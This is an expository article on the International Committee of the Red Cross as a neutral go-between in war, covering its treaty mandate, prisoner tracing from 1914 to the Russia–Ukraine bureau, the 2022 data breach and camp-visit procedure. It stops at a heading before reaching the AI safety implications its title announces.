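# The International Committee of the Red Cross as a neutral go-between in war, and what its record implies for a neutral AI safety body

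## What the ICRC is and what law it works under

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private humanitarian organisation based in Geneva that works on both sides of a war at once. It gives medical care and other relief, passes information about prisoners between enemies, and sends representatives, called delegates, into prison camps to see how the captors treat the people held there.

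The capture of a single soldier shows why a neutral go-between is useful. His own army knows only that he did not come back. He may be dead, in hiding or in a camp. His family knows even less. The enemy knows where he is, but the two governments have probably closed their embassies, and neither has much reason to believe what the other announces about its prisoners. So someone has to pass his name to his own side, and someone the captor will admit has to go and see him. Lawyers call each party to a war a belligerent, and the belligerent that holds a prisoner the detaining power.

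The ICRC was first concerned with wounded soldiers and took up this work a few years after its founding. *Article 123* (2021), a chapter of the ICRC's own legal commentary on the prisoner-of-war treaty, traces the change to the distress of families who did not know what had happened to their relatives. In 1870, during the war between France and Prussia, the ICRC opened an office in Basel to find out. The latest of that office's several successors is the Central Tracing Agency ("the Agency").

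### A private association with treaty duties

The ICRC began with Henry Dunant, a Genevan who wrote *A Memory of Solferino* about the wounded on an Italian battlefield. He proposed that each country set up a relief society in peacetime, and that states sign a treaty to protect the wounded. Gustave Moynier, who chaired a Geneva charity called the Society for Public Welfare, took up both proposals and on 17 February 1863 brought together a committee of five, including Dunant. According to the ICRC, the group named itself an "International and permanent Committee" at its first session. Its purpose was international, but its members all lived in Geneva, and all members since have been Swiss.

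Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), the ICRC is an association under article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, the same legal form that Swiss clubs and charities use. It has between 15 and 25 members, all Swiss citizens, and the sitting members choose the new ones. All but the president and vice-president are volunteers. The members form the Assembly, in which no government has a seat. The Assembly sets strategy, adopts doctrine and approves the budget.

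Despite its international name, the ICRC admits only Swiss citizens as members, and it treats this as the source of its independence. Because the members all come from one country and choose their own successors, they do not owe their places to any outside government or interest group. A committee with members from many countries would also, in most large wars, include people from opposing sides. The drawback is a close tie to Switzerland, which has interests of its own.

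The ICRC is formally a Swiss association, but states treat it as something more. Its headquarters agreement with the Swiss Federal Council (Switzerland's government) guarantees its independence and recognises its international juridical personality, meaning that it can hold rights and duties under international law. Its largest difference from an ordinary charity is that treaties name it. The states that signed the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the protection of war victims, gave it particular tasks, which its statutes repeat. It is to run the Agency, work for the faithful application of the law of war, and "take cognizance" of complaints about breaches of that law. It may receive and act on these complaints, but it has no power to rule on them.

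### National Societies and protecting powers

The ICRC is easy to confuse with the National Societies and their federation. A National Society is one country's own Red Cross or Red Crescent organisation, such as the British Red Cross. Most countries have one, and the societies, their federation and the ICRC together make up what its members call the Movement. At home, a National Society helps the public authorities with humanitarian work, so an enemy has little reason to trust it. Dunant's plan left the fieldwork to these societies, and the committee in Geneva did not intend to do any. According to the ICRC, the societies of countries at war asked it to send its own people because belligerents saw the societies as too close to their governments.

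A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one belligerent's interests and nationals in enemy territory. If countries A and B go to war and break off relations, A may ask neutral C to act for it. If B agrees, C's diplomats visit A's prisoners in B and take up their complaints. C represents A in these dealings, whereas the ICRC represents neither side and offers both the same service. States have seldom appointed protecting powers since 1949, so the ICRC now does much of the work that the treaties divided between it and the protecting powers.

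### The law, from 1914 to 1949

When the First World War began, the ICRC had almost no basis in treaty law. It had about ten members and no mandate to protect prisoners of war, according to its *International Prisoners-of-War Agency* (2007). A visitor recalled in *The First "Prisoners of War Agency" Geneva 1914–1918* that its headquarters were a small three-room flat.

The law on prisoners at that date was a short set of articles in the Hague Regulations, which states had agreed in 1899 and revised in 1907. The articles required each belligerent to open an information bureau and answer enquiries about prisoners. But the bureau did not have to give the other government each prisoner's individual record until peace was concluded, which was too late to help families during the war. Relief societies could get permission to distribute aid in the camps, but the rules did not require a belligerent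 to deal with the committee in Geneva.

The committee did have a mandate from its own Movement, because the International Red Cross Conference in Washington had asked it in 1912 to help prisoners of war. The ICRC relied on this mandate when it wrote to the National Societies on 15 August 1914 to propose a central office. Twelve days later its president, Gustave Ador, announced that the office existed. Governments then chose to send it their lists. Much of the later law developed in the same way. The ICRC did something without clear authority, the belligerents found it useful or at least tolerable, and the next treaty included it.

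The war exposed gaps in the Hague rules. Belligerents closed some of them through special agreements in Berne in 1917 and 1918, and in 1921 the International Red Cross Conference asked for a separate convention on prisoners, according to *Geneva Convention on Prisoners of War, 1929* (1929), the Swedish legal site lagen.nu's edition of the treaty that followed.

The *Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, which states adopted in Geneva on 27 July 1929, required each belligerent's information bureau to report captures immediately, both through the protecting powers and through a central agency in a neutral country (articles 77 and 79). The ICRC was to propose the organisation of that agency "if they consider it necessary". The treaty gave the ICRC a much weaker position on camp visits. Article 86 gave the delegates of protecting powers the right to go anywhere that prisoners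 of war lived and, as a general rule, to talk to them without witnesses. The ICRC had to rely on article 88, a single sentence under which nothing in the treaty stood in the way of its humanitarian work "with the consent of the belligerents concerned".

The ICRC's *Geneva Convention of 27 July 1929* (1998) describes article 88 as recognition of a general mandate and as the basis on which delegates visited the camps. The visits did go ahead on that basis, but the description seems a generous reading of the article's wording. Article 88 does not oblige belligerents to admit the ICRC, so a government that turned it away in 1940 did not breach that article.

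The treaty also left many people out. Under article 82, it bound belligerents only towards others that had joined it, and the Soviet Union had not. John Fletcher, in his *Introduction* to Jean-Claude Favez's history *The Red Cross and the Holocaust*, gives this as the reason the ICRC could do nothing for the Soviet prisoners who died in vast numbers in German hands. It explains why the ICRC had no text to invoke, but Germany was responsible for the deaths. Most civilians had no protection either. A Red Cross conference in Tokyo in 1934 had produced a draft treaty for some of them, but no state had ratified it when war broke out in 1939.

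In 1949 states replaced the 1929 text and added a convention for civilians. There are now four Geneva Conventions. In wars between states, they all protect people in the hands of a party to the conflict to which those people do not belong, according to *The transmission of information by the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency* (Loehner and Milosevic Lepotic, 2024). The most important one for prisoners is the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949), or Third Convention. Most of the ICRC's work with prisoners is based on three of its articles.

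- Article 122 obliges each belligerent to set up an information bureau at the outbreak of a conflict. The bureau must forward each prisoner's particulars "by the most rapid means", again both through the protecting powers and through the central agency. The particulars include his name, rank, serial number and date of birth, and the name and address of the person to inform.
- Article 123 provides for the agency itself, in a neutral country. It collects whatever it can learn about prisoners, through official or private channels, and sends it to the country they serve. The wording about the ICRC is almost the same as in 1929, but since 1949 the Agency has been the ICRC's own responsibility, as the ICRC (2020) notes in its guide to the treaty.
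- Article 126 gives protecting powers the right to visit every place where there are prisoners of war, to choose the places themselves, and to interview prisoners without witnesses. One further sentence gives ICRC delegates "the same prerogatives".

That sentence in article 126 is the main legal change. Before 1949 the ICRC asked for permission to visit; since then a detaining power in a war between states has had a duty to let it in. The ICRC's *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021) says the article recognized a supervisory role that the ICRC was already playing. It also holds that the ICRC's access to detainees in such wars is now customary law, which would bind even a state outside the treaty.

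The duty has two limits. A detaining power may prohibit visits for reasons of "imperative military necessity", but only as an exceptional and temporary measure. The ICRC also needs the detaining power's approval for each delegate it appoints. This allows the detaining power to reject a particular person, but no reasonable reading of the rule lets it reject everyone the ICRC puts forward.

Beyond the visits and the Agency, the ICRC has a right of initiative, which is the right to offer its services. In wars between states this rests on article 9 of the Third Convention, which covers any other humanitarian work for prisoners and still requires consent. In civil wars it rests on article 3, and the ICRC's position is far weaker. Captured rebels do not have the status of prisoners of war, so article 126 does not apply to them. An impartial humanitarian body, "such as" the ICRC, "may offer its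 services" to each side, and either side may decline. Applying article 3 does not affect the parties' legal status, which removes one reason for a government to decline, since it can admit the ICRC to its prisons without giving the rebels legal recognition.

### What the ICRC gives up, and what it gets

The ICRC regularly uses four words to describe itself. Neutrality means taking no side in a war, or in political, racial, religious or ideological disputes. Impartiality means helping people according to their need, whichever side they belong to. Independence means that no government or other outside body directs its work. Confidentiality means that the ICRC raises complaints privately with the responsible authority, in what it calls confidential representations, and condemns publicly only as a last resort.

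Impartiality and neutrality are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. An army surgeon who treats the most badly wounded first, friend or enemy, is impartial but not neutral, because she wears one side's uniform and wants that side to win. The ICRC aims to be both, and its neutrality is what persuades a warring party to let the ICRC into its camps.

Through these commitments, the ICRC in effect gives up public judgement and enforcement in exchange for access to names, camps, and conversations with prisoners that no guard overhears. Nobody ever signed a contract in those terms, and the two concessions have different origins.

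The law itself gives the ICRC no power of enforcement. Article 129 of the Third Convention makes states responsible for prosecuting serious violations. Under Article 132, the belligerents must agree between themselves on how to conduct an enquiry into an alleged violation. Article 130 lists the grave breaches that states must punish, which include wilful killing, torture and denial of a fair trial, but not refusing a visit from the ICRC.

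The ICRC's public restraint is its own policy, and Article 126 does not ask delegates to keep quiet about what they see. The ICRC argues that belligerents would stop admitting it if its visits led to press statements. Fletcher writes that during the Second World War the fear, in its strongest form, was that if the ICRC seemed to favour one side, the other might repudiate the Conventions altogether, and the prisoners the ICRC could still reach would lose what protection they had.

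It is hard to tell how much of the ICRC's access results from this restraint. A detaining power may have other reasons to open its camps, most obviously that the enemy holds its soldiers too. This motive, known as reciprocity, would operate to some extent even if the ICRC were less discreet. The arrangement is also one-sided, because a government can benefit from the ICRC's discretion and still refuse a visit. The ICRC can then ask again, ask other governments to press for access, or say publicly that it was refused.

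## How lists of prisoners pass between enemies

Passing on names requires much less of a government than opening its camps. The government only has to reveal whom it holds, without letting anyone in or answering for how it treats its prisoners, and it can send the list to Geneva instead of dealing with the enemy. The ICRC developed its method for these exchanges during the First World War, and its office for the war between Russia and Ukraine still uses a recognisable version of it.

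### The card index of 1914

The ICRC set up the International Prisoners-of-War Agency on 21 August 1914. Its first volunteers were friends and relatives of the committee's members. Within weeks the armies in Belgium and France had taken prisoners by the tens and hundreds of thousands, and families were writing to Geneva faster than the volunteers could reply. Swissinfo's *How the ICRC stood by First World War prisoners* (2014) reports that 16,500 letters arrived each day, while *The Tracing Archives*, by the ICRC's archivists, gives a range of 15,000 to 30,000. By the end of 1914 about 1,200 people, most of them women, were working for the Agency in Geneva's Rath Museum.

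Most of the letters asked whether a particular man was alive. The answer might be in the lists of names that governments had sent, but nobody could read through thousands of lists for each letter. The ICRC historian Daniel Palmieri told Swissinfo that Renée-Marguerite Cramer, a librarian who became head of a department, had the idea of using index cards linked to catalogues. In 1918 she became the first woman on the committee.

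The detaining power first sent the Agency in Geneva a list of the men it had captured. It also sent lists of prisoners who had changed camp, and replies to requests about individuals. The Agency gave each list a reference number and kept it. The lists and related papers now fill 2,413 volumes, according to the ICRC's *The International Prisoners-of-War Agency* (2007).

Typists then made a card for each name. According to the ICRC's *Reading the card and finding the reference number*, the card held the prisoner's surname, first name, service number and date of birth, and the reference number of the list on which his name appeared. Like a card in a library catalogue, it held little information itself but showed a clerk where to look. The card of Brahma Camara, a Senegalese private in the French army whom German troops had captured, has the number P.90722, which refers to the list he appears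 on. If a prisoner moved from camp to camp, his card could have several such numbers. About 100 people worked in the typing department, which also copied lists and printed circulars and lists of the missing.

When a family wrote to the Agency about a missing man, clerks made a different kind of card. They wrote down his name and service number, how the family thought he had disappeared, the family's address and, later, a summary of what the Agency had found out. They threw the letter away once they had made the card, so the reference numbers still on many of these cards are for letters that no longer exist.

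The clerks kept a separate index for each national army. A match between a prisoner's card and an enquiry card meant that the captor had registered the missing man. The Agency then told his family where he was, and they could write to him. In the Franco-Belgian section, 40 people looked after two and a half million cards of both kinds. Anyone who took a card out of its box, for example to compare it with a letter, put a longer card with the main details in its place so that colleagues could still find the man.

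When nothing matched a missing man, the Agency could ask his comrades. It kept another index of the missing, sorted by regiment and company, so that it could find prisoners who had served beside him and ask what they had seen. One French prisoner, Le Bourbout, described from a camp at Afion Kara Hissar in Turkey how Arthur Doucet had died at sea. The ICRC's *Accounts*, a selection of such replies, includes one from a soldier who had tried to rescue his comrade Clovis Brissol at the Fort de Brimont. The answers were often bad news, but the people who had seen a soldier die were quite likely to be in enemy camps, where neither his family nor his army could question them.

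The Agency did similar work for civilians whom the war had cut off from their relatives. Florica Andreescu, a Romanian woman under Austro-Hungarian occupation, used it to send the message "We are all well" to her husband in the unoccupied part of the country.

### Captain de Gaulle's capture

The ICRC has put the cards online on its site *Prisoners of the First World War*. The examples there include the cards of Captain Charles de Gaulle, later president of France, whom the French army believed had been killed when he had been captured.

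On 2 March 1916 a German attack overran the company de Gaulle was commanding at Douaumont, near Verdun. A German soldier bayoneted him through the thigh, and he fainted. *Les cinq évasions du capitaine de Gaulle* (Lebougre, 2000) reports that the French listed him as missing and his colonel took him for dead. General Pétain, who commanded at Verdun, awarded him the Legion of Honour in the belief that he had died, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gaulle, Charles de* (2020). Everyone on the French side was acting in good faith, and only the Germans could tell them that he was alive.

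One notice of capture would not have been enough to keep track of him. The Germans treated him in a hospital at Mainz and then sent him to Osnabrück. In June, after hearing of a plan to escape by boat, they moved him to a transit camp at Neisse, and two days later to Szczuczyn, far to the east. In October, after he had tried to dig through a wall, they sent him to Ingolstadt in Bavaria, where they kept habitual escapers. He had been held in five places in a little over seven months, and he had two more years of captivity ahead of him. His biographers disagree about the route, and 1914-1918-online has him going to Friedberg first. Each transfer could mean that the Agency needed another list, and another reference number on a card, before a letter could reach him.

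### How much of the war the index covered

The Agency's published totals vary, partly because some are for cards and others for people. The ICRC's 2007 account gives six million cards for the whole archive, including those that clerks made from families' enquiries. Swissinfo gives seven million, but this may be a slip, since an information box on the same page gives six million. The ICRC's website lets visitors search five million cards, which it describes as one for each prisoner or detainee. That is hard to reconcile with the number of prisoners in the files, and many men probably have several cards.

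Estimates of how many people the files cover differ less. The 2007 account gives two million prisoners, while the ICRC's *1914-1918 war* (2014) says that volunteers made cards and lists for nearly two and a half million during and after the war. The armies captured about seven million soldiers in all, so the Agency's files cover roughly a third of them.

The ICRC attributes part of the gap to Italy and Austria-Hungary exchanging their lists directly instead of through the Agency, which left the files on their soldiers incomplete. The Russian file, which the Danish Red Cross was compiling, is also incomplete. The family of a man missing from the Geneva index may still have received news of him, but a letter to Geneva was less likely to help them.

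### Why enemies sent their lists

No law obliged governments in 1914 to send their lists of prisoners to Geneva, but they had good reasons to do so. France and Germany each knew which of the other's soldiers it had captured, and each wanted to know which of its own soldiers were prisoners. Neither had to trust the other much, because each could stop sending names if the other did. A government that held back its lists would also have had to face its own soldiers' families, thousands of whom were asking for news every day.

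Germany also lost little by sharing this information. De Gaulle's army already knew that it had lost him, and learning that he was in a German hospital did not return him to duty or reveal anything useful about German forces. A prisoner's name, service number and date of birth have little military value, though they matter enormously to his family.

Letters and parcels were riskier for a captor than lists because they could help prisoners escape, as de Gaulle's own captivity shows. His mother sent him a food parcel containing a bottle of picric acid, supposedly for chilblains. He drank it, developed the symptoms of jaundice and got himself moved to a hospital that was easier to leave than the fort. He walked out in disguise on 29 October 1916 and was free for a week. Later he devised a code for writing to his family, gave it to a French officer whom the Germans were sending home on health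 grounds, and received civilian clothes piece by piece for another attempt.

The argument that a captor gives up little by sharing names assumes that the captor has nothing to hide. If guards have killed a prisoner, or if a government wants to try him as a criminal or use him as a bargaining chip, listing him means admitting something the captor would rather not. The exchange therefore works best for prisoners whom the captor already intends to treat as prisoners of war.

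A single office also saved a lot of work. The Agency had 14 national card indexes, four for Germany and its allies and ten for the countries on the other side. If every government had exchanged lists directly with every government on the other side, there could have been up to 40 channels, though the true number would have been lower because some of these countries were not at war with one another. Through a central office, each government needed only one. Italy and Austria-Hungary held large numbers of each other's men, so a central office would have saved them little work, which may be part of the reason they managed without Geneva.

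A government that received an enemy's list learned the names of its own men in that enemy's camps. The Agency could do more because it received all the lists and all the enquiries. It could ask a Frenchman in Turkey about a shipmate, or check one family's enquiry against lists from several captors, which a government could not easily do.

### Letters and food parcels in the Second World War

On 14 September 1939, two weeks into the Second World War, the ICRC opened the Central Prisoners of War Agency on the same model, this time under a treaty that provided for it. The clerks again made a card for each name, noting every list on which it appeared, and filed the cards by nation. By the end of the war they had about 36 million cards, six times the number from the First World War, although this too is a count of cards, not people.

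The main innovation, the capture card, came in 1940. Each prisoner filled one in on arrival at a camp, and it was sent to Geneva. Before this, the Agency had depended on officials in the detaining power to compile a list and copy every name correctly. The card reduced the harm caused by delays and misspellings, but a government could still hide a prisoner by not posting the card.

The Agency's original task was to centralise information, but once it knew a man's name and camp, it could send other things by the same route. It soon began forwarding letters between prisoners and their families, then photographs, official papers and personal belongings. *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* (Farré, 2012) describes the ICRC as becoming a kind of international "postman" for prisoners of war.

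Food parcels were the heaviest part of the traffic. A typical parcel started at the American Red Cross in Philadelphia and crossed the Atlantic on a ship that the American or British government had paid for but that flew the ICRC's flag. It went from Lisbon to a warehouse in Switzerland, then by sealed rail car to a prisoner-of-war camp in Germany. The fleet's ten ships made 127 Atlantic voyages, at first to Genoa and later to Lisbon. During the war the American Red Cross moved more than 200,000 tonnes of goods for Allied prisoners, worth an estimated 168 million dollars.

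Farré calls the ICRC one essential link in the relief chain. The Allies supplied most of the money and goods, and the National Societies packed the parcels. The ICRC contributed a flag and an address that both sides accepted, so goods from one belligerent could enter another's territory. It offered the same service to both sides, but most of the relief went to Allied prisoners because Germany held most of the captured soldiers.

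The work changed the ICRC, which grew from a small office before the war to a staff of about 3,400, including volunteers, by the end of 1944. That figure covers the whole organisation, not only the Agency. The new staff included specialists in transport, communications and record-keeping, who did not fit easily into a body that Geneva's upper classes had run as a philanthropic committee.

The system depended on how the captor classified a person. Germany accepted it for prisoners of war and, under similar rules, for enemy civilians interned at the outbreak of war. It classified concentration camp inmates separately, and it refused to give the ICRC information on Jewish detainees, so there was no list of them to match.

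### The bureau for Russia and Ukraine

The ICRC made the Agency permanent in 1960. It has added temporary teams for particular wars, such as a task force for the Gulf War in 1991 and a unit of about 50 for Iraq in 2003. Each worked in Geneva for a few months before the ICRC moved the work to the region. The bureau for the war between Russia and Ukraine opened in March 2022 and is still in Geneva, with about 60 staff of 26 nationalities, according to the ICRC (2026).

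Each side's information bureau sends the ICRC in Geneva the names of the enemy soldiers and civilians in its hands, including the dead. The ICRC passes the names to the other side and checks them against enquiries from families. When the two sides have no direct contact, the ICRC carries messages between them but does not negotiate, according to *МККК* (the Russian abbreviation for the ICRC), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

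Much of the bureau's work would have been familiar to Cramer. It still receives capture cards and compares captors' lists with families' requests. It also uses websites, social media and the names that delegates register on camp visits. Its staff map the links between people who disappeared at the same place and time or served in the same unit, so that news of one may help to explain what happened to others. The 1914 index by regiment and company served the same purpose.

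An enquiry today can begin much as one did in 1916. Chernykh, in *Мама, я жив* ("Mama, I'm alive"), tells of Elena, from the Russian city of Tyumen, whose conscript son was serving in the Kursk region. On 6 August 2024 he texted her for her birthday, and then his phone went dead. The next day she read that Ukrainian troops had crossed the border. The recruitment office assured her that conscripts could not be in a combat zone. She rang morgues and hospitals, watched Ukrainian videos of prisoners, and left a search request on the ICRC's hotline. Photographs of her son that she had shared with other parents turned up on Ukrainian channels with claims that he was dead. Other parents told her of people demanding money for information. Families today can find far more information than those of 1916, but much of it is false, which makes official confirmation more valuable.

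Vedomosti's *МККК получил более 300 000 запросов о поиске пропавших в украинском конфликте* (2026) reports the latest totals from the ICRC's Russian service. From March 2022 to the end of October 2026, the ICRC registered 302,000 requests to find missing soldiers and civilians from both sides. Over the same period it told 19,000 families what had happened to a relative or where the relative was, about one family for every sixteen requests.

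The ICRC was looking for 205,000 people at the end of January 2026 and 266,000 six months later, an increase of about 10,000 a month. Comparisons with the first years of the war are less reliable because in 2025 the ICRC began to include preliminary requests that families had not yet formalised. The number of families who have received news has grown more slowly. It was about 8,000 by the end of January 2024, according to Swissinfo, and has a little more than doubled since.

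The ratio of answers to requests does not measure how well the bureau does its job, because the bureau can pass on only what the two governments send it or what it finds out for itself. About 90 per cent of the missing were military when Le Poidevin reported on them for Reuters in early 2025, and many of them have probably died on ground that neither side can search. No captor holds those men, so none can list them. By the end of July 2026 the two sides had notified the bureau of almost 23,200 people, mainly prisoners of war, some of whom have since gone home. It had answered almost 18,000 families by then, which suggests that most of the shortfall arises before a name reaches Geneva. The two figures match only loosely, however, because the bureau can inform only families who have made a request, and some of the answers concern people who were never prisoners.

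Ukrainian officials blame Russia for part of the shortfall. Artur Dobroserdov, Ukraine's commissioner for missing persons, has said that Russian lists reach the Agency four to six months after capture and often leave names out, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Dmytro Lubinets, the commissioner for human rights, said that almost 40 per cent of the Ukrainians who had returned from captivity had been listed as missing, according to Ukrinform's *Almost 40% of Ukrainians who returned home from Russian captivity*. Both men speak for one side in the war, and neither statement comes with data that an outsider could check. Lubinets's figure is still the stronger evidence, because Ukraine can check the returned prisoners against its own records.

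Russia has also barred ICRC delegates from its prisons since 2024, so they cannot learn prisoners' names through visits either. Ukrainian officials cited in Stanovych (2026), *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024*, say that about 1,500 captives whom Russia has never confirmed as prisoners now face prosecution. A captive soldier's wife told Stanovych that when families do locate a relative, Russia moves him and they lose contact again.

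The exchange has also helped Russian families. Kommersant reports that the ICRC's work with the office of Russia's human rights commissioner had helped locate more than 1,700 Russian citizens in Ukrainian captivity by July 2026.

Prisoners' letters still depend on the lists of names. By the end of July 2026 the bureau had helped to pass more than 41,200 letters to and from prisoners between the two sides. The ICRC and the National Societies had also delivered more than 34,300 short personal messages directly. In October the ICRC's *Ukraine* (2026) was encouraging families to write, but only the families of confirmed prisoners, so someone whose name the captor has not sent is left out of this system too. The ICRC admits that it cannot say how many of the letters arrive, because it hands them to the authorities, who are responsible for distributing them.

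### The intrusion of 2022

Two months before the ICRC opened the bureau, it discovered that someone had broken into the servers holding another of its registers, for the Restoring Family Links programme. Through this programme, the ICRC and the National Societies look for people separated from their relatives by war, disaster or migration. It had been reuniting an average of 12 missing people a day with their families, according to ASIS International's *Cyberattack Harvests Sensitive Data on People Helped by the Red Cross*.

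The ICRC (2022) found that the intruders got in on 9 November 2021 through a critical flaw in login software. A fix already existed, but the ICRC, which installs tens of thousands of fixes a year, had not installed it in time. Once inside, the intruders posed as legitimate users and administrators, which let them read the data even though the ICRC had encrypted it. A security company that the ICRC had hired noticed an anomaly, and on 18 January 2022, 70 days after the break-in, the ICRC established what had happened.

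The servers held names, locations and contact details for more than 515,000 people, among them missing persons, their families and detainees. Fox 2 Detroit's *Red Cross cyber attack exposed data on 515,000 vulnerable people* (2022) reported that the information came from at least 60 Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The ICRC presumes that the intruders copied the data, but it knows of no case in which anyone published or sold it. The intruders deleted nothing and never asked for a ransom. They had written code for those particular servers, which the ICRC takes as evidence that they chose the target deliberately. The ICRC does not know who they were. It publicly appealed to them not to share or use the data and offered to talk to them in confidence, as it would with any party to a war.

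The break-in suggests that lists of names are not always harmless. A list sent from one government to another names the receiving government's own soldiers, whom it already knows. But the ICRC's register covers people from all sides, including refugees, detainees and relatives who have given their current addresses in the hope of being found. A government or armed group that some of them had fled could use such a file to find them. The ICRC has declined to say where the people on the servers came from, citing their safety.

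Centralisation and computers together increase this risk. The archive of the 1914 Agency takes up 400 metres of shelving, and nobody could have copied it unnoticed. Leaving the data scattered among 60 societies would have made it harder to steal all at once, but also much harder to match. The ICRC kept the central system. It took the compromised servers offline and restored the service, with two-factor login and better intruder detection, after outside testers had tried to break in. It also had to find the people affected and tell them, by telephone, by letter and sometimes by sending staff to remote villages. Most of those it reached asked it to keep looking for their relatives.

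## How camp visits work

A family can learn from a list that a man is alive and which camp he is in, but not whether the guards beat him or let him see a doctor. To find that out, someone has to go into the camp and talk to him, and today that person is usually an ICRC delegate.

### Agreeing the terms

The ICRC settles the terms of a visit with the detaining power before any delegate enters the camp. In a war between states it can cite article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention, but in a civil war or a period of political violence it has to negotiate. According to *Protection of detainees* (Aeschlimann, 2005), permission may come as an exchange of letters, a safe-conduct signed by a minister or a spoken promise, and some governments have signed formal agreements, as Azerbaijan did in 2000. Aeschlimann ran the ICRC division responsible for this work, so he knew the method first-hand and had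 an interest in its reputation.

The ICRC asks for the same terms whatever form the permission takes, and it calls them non-negotiable. It asks to see every prisoner its agreement covers, enter every part of the site, talk in private with prisoners it chooses, and return as often as it needs. It also asks for a full list of the prisoners or permission to compile one.

The ICRC insists on access to every prisoner the agreement covers, because a commandant who could choose which prisoners the delegates met would probably choose the healthy and the obedient. In a civil war, the ICRC first seeks access to captured fighters and to civilians arrested for supporting the other side. Delegates often find ordinary criminals in the same cells whose needs are as great or greater, and the ICRC then tries to help them too.

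Delegates ask to see the whole camp, including the punishment cells, infirmary, kitchens, latrines and interrogation rooms. This makes it harder for a commandant to hide a badly beaten prisoner, though he could still move the prisoner elsewhere before they arrive.

Private interviews protect prisoners from intimidation. A prisoner is likely to say that the food is fine, even when it isn't, if a guard is listening. Another prisoner may be an informer, so the ICRC wants nobody else to overhear.

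The delegates' right to return protects detainees who have talked to them. If the guards punish a detainee for what he said, the delegates can find out on their next visit, and the guards know this. Repeat visits also matter because, as Aeschlimann says, a single visit has few lasting benefits. A commandant can ignore recommendations more easily if nobody will come back to ask about them.

These terms depend on one another. The ICRC needs a list of prisoners' names because delegates cannot check on a man after an interview unless they know his name, but the list is of little use if the captor can bar them from the building where he sleeps. A government that offers to accept most of the terms may therefore be conceding much less than it seems to.

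The ICRC does not insist on unannounced visits, so a camp commandant will often know that its delegates are coming. The ICRC may try to negotiate extra terms, including visits at short notice or without notice, permission to hand out supplies, and automatic notification of arrests and transfers.

### From the gate to the written report

A visiting team can be a single delegate or a dozen people. Most of its members specialise in visits to prisoners, but a doctor, an engineer, a nutritionist or an interpreter may join them. The ICRC may visit a place every week in a crisis, but elsewhere it may visit once a year or less often.

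A visit begins with a talk with the commandant. The delegates explain what they intend to do and ask for the number of prisoners, a list of their names and a plan of the buildings. The commandant can describe how the camp runs, what has changed since the last visit and what problems he has. The delegates take no position on why he is holding anyone, which probably makes the conversation easier because he does not have to defend the arrests or the war.

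Staff then take the delegates around the site. Having officials present does little harm at this stage, because the delegates mainly want to see the buildings and learn how the place works. They can count beds, look at the water supply and compare the rooms with the plan. They also meet the guards, whose account of the camp may differ from the commandant's.

The delegates register prisoners they consider at risk by recording their identities, which the ICRC enters in a database at its headquarters. On later visits they check whether each prisoner is still there and, if not, ask where he has gone. Registration makes it harder for a captor to deny having held someone. Aeschlimann says registration can deter disappearances, but only if the detaining authority understands and accepts it and the delegates keep coming back. It is most useful when people are likely to disappear during interrogation,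 some time after their arrest, and it cannot help people whose captors kill them on the day of capture.

The private interviews usually take up most of the visit. The delegates choose the prisoners and the place, which might be a cell, the library or the exercise yard, and within reason there is no time limit. They bring an interpreter if they can. Otherwise they may have to use another prisoner, which weakens the privacy they negotiated.

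A prisoner can talk about his health, his family, the guards and the places he was held before. The delegates compare his account with other interviews and with what they saw on the tour. The ICRC uses information from an interview in its talks with the authorities only if the prisoner has given express and informed consent.

At the end of the visit, the delegates meet the commandant again, tell him what they found, discuss recommendations and note his answers. He can fix some problems himself, such as the use of a punishment cell. For others, the delegates have to go to higher authorities. Aeschlimann gives the example of slow courts, which overcrowd prisons by keeping people waiting for trial.

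The ICRC then gives the responsible authorities a confidential written report of its findings and recommendations. Later reports may cover several camps or a single problem across the whole system. If the authorities want to improve conditions but lack the means, the ICRC may also train staff, repair the water system or supply medicine. On the next visit, the delegates can see whether anything has changed.

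### How these terms became law

During the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the ICRC distributed parcels to prisoners and forwarded their letters. It started visiting camps regularly in the First World War, and had to negotiate permission with the belligerents. By the ICRC's count, its delegates made 54 tours and visited 524 camps, about ten per tour, in Africa and Asia as well as Europe.

A delegate's report from that war dealt with food, hygiene, medical care, work, letters, recreation and religious services. A visitor could observe most of these or ask the commandant about them, but violence by guards had no heading of its own. The ICRC published its reports at the time, which it would not do now. Many prisoners lived and worked in detachments at factories, farms and mines, so a tour of the main camps could not show a delegate how all of them lived.

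The 1929 Convention gave even protecting powers a right to private interviews only "as a general rule", so a captor could make exceptions. Germany restricted private talks, and so did the United States. By July 1945 the American State Department had refused to let visitors from the YMCA, which did welfare work in the camps, interview prisoners alone. It argued that the YMCA should not have a privilege that the International Red Cross lacked, which suggests that ICRC delegates in the United States were also working without full privacy.

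In 1949 the drafters removed the qualification, so states could no longer depart from the visiting procedure. Aeschlimann attributes this largely to the ICRC's visit in June 1944 to Theresienstadt, a camp the Nazis had staged for visitors, where the delegate could not speak privately to the Jewish inmates. The explanation is plausible for private interviews, but the people at Theresienstadt were civilians, so the visit bears more directly on the parallel rule in the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, than on article 126.

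In *Hidden presences*, the historian Neville Wylie offers a broader reason why the 1949 treaty emphasized inspection. He argues that prisoners' families had become influential during the First World War, and that the drafters in 1929 expected them to keep shaping public debate and government policy. But the families' influence declined sharply in the Second World War, so in 1949 the drafters looked for other ways to hold governments to the rules, above all inspection by neutrals.

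In the decades after 1949, the ICRC standardised its conditions for visits and applied them beyond wars between states, to civil wars and to people imprisoned for political reasons. States then copied the conditions into treaties that created other inspectors, including the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture in 1987. In 2004 the ICRC visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places across more than 80 countries. At the time of Aeschlimann's article, about three-quarters of the situations in which it was visiting detainees were not armed conflicts.

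In figures like the 2004 total, "visited" seems to mean that delegates had access to the place and its inmates, not that they interviewed each person privately. Delegates registered only 29,076 people for the first time that year, about one in twenty of those visited, and could not have had long private talks with all the others.

### Whether visits improve conditions

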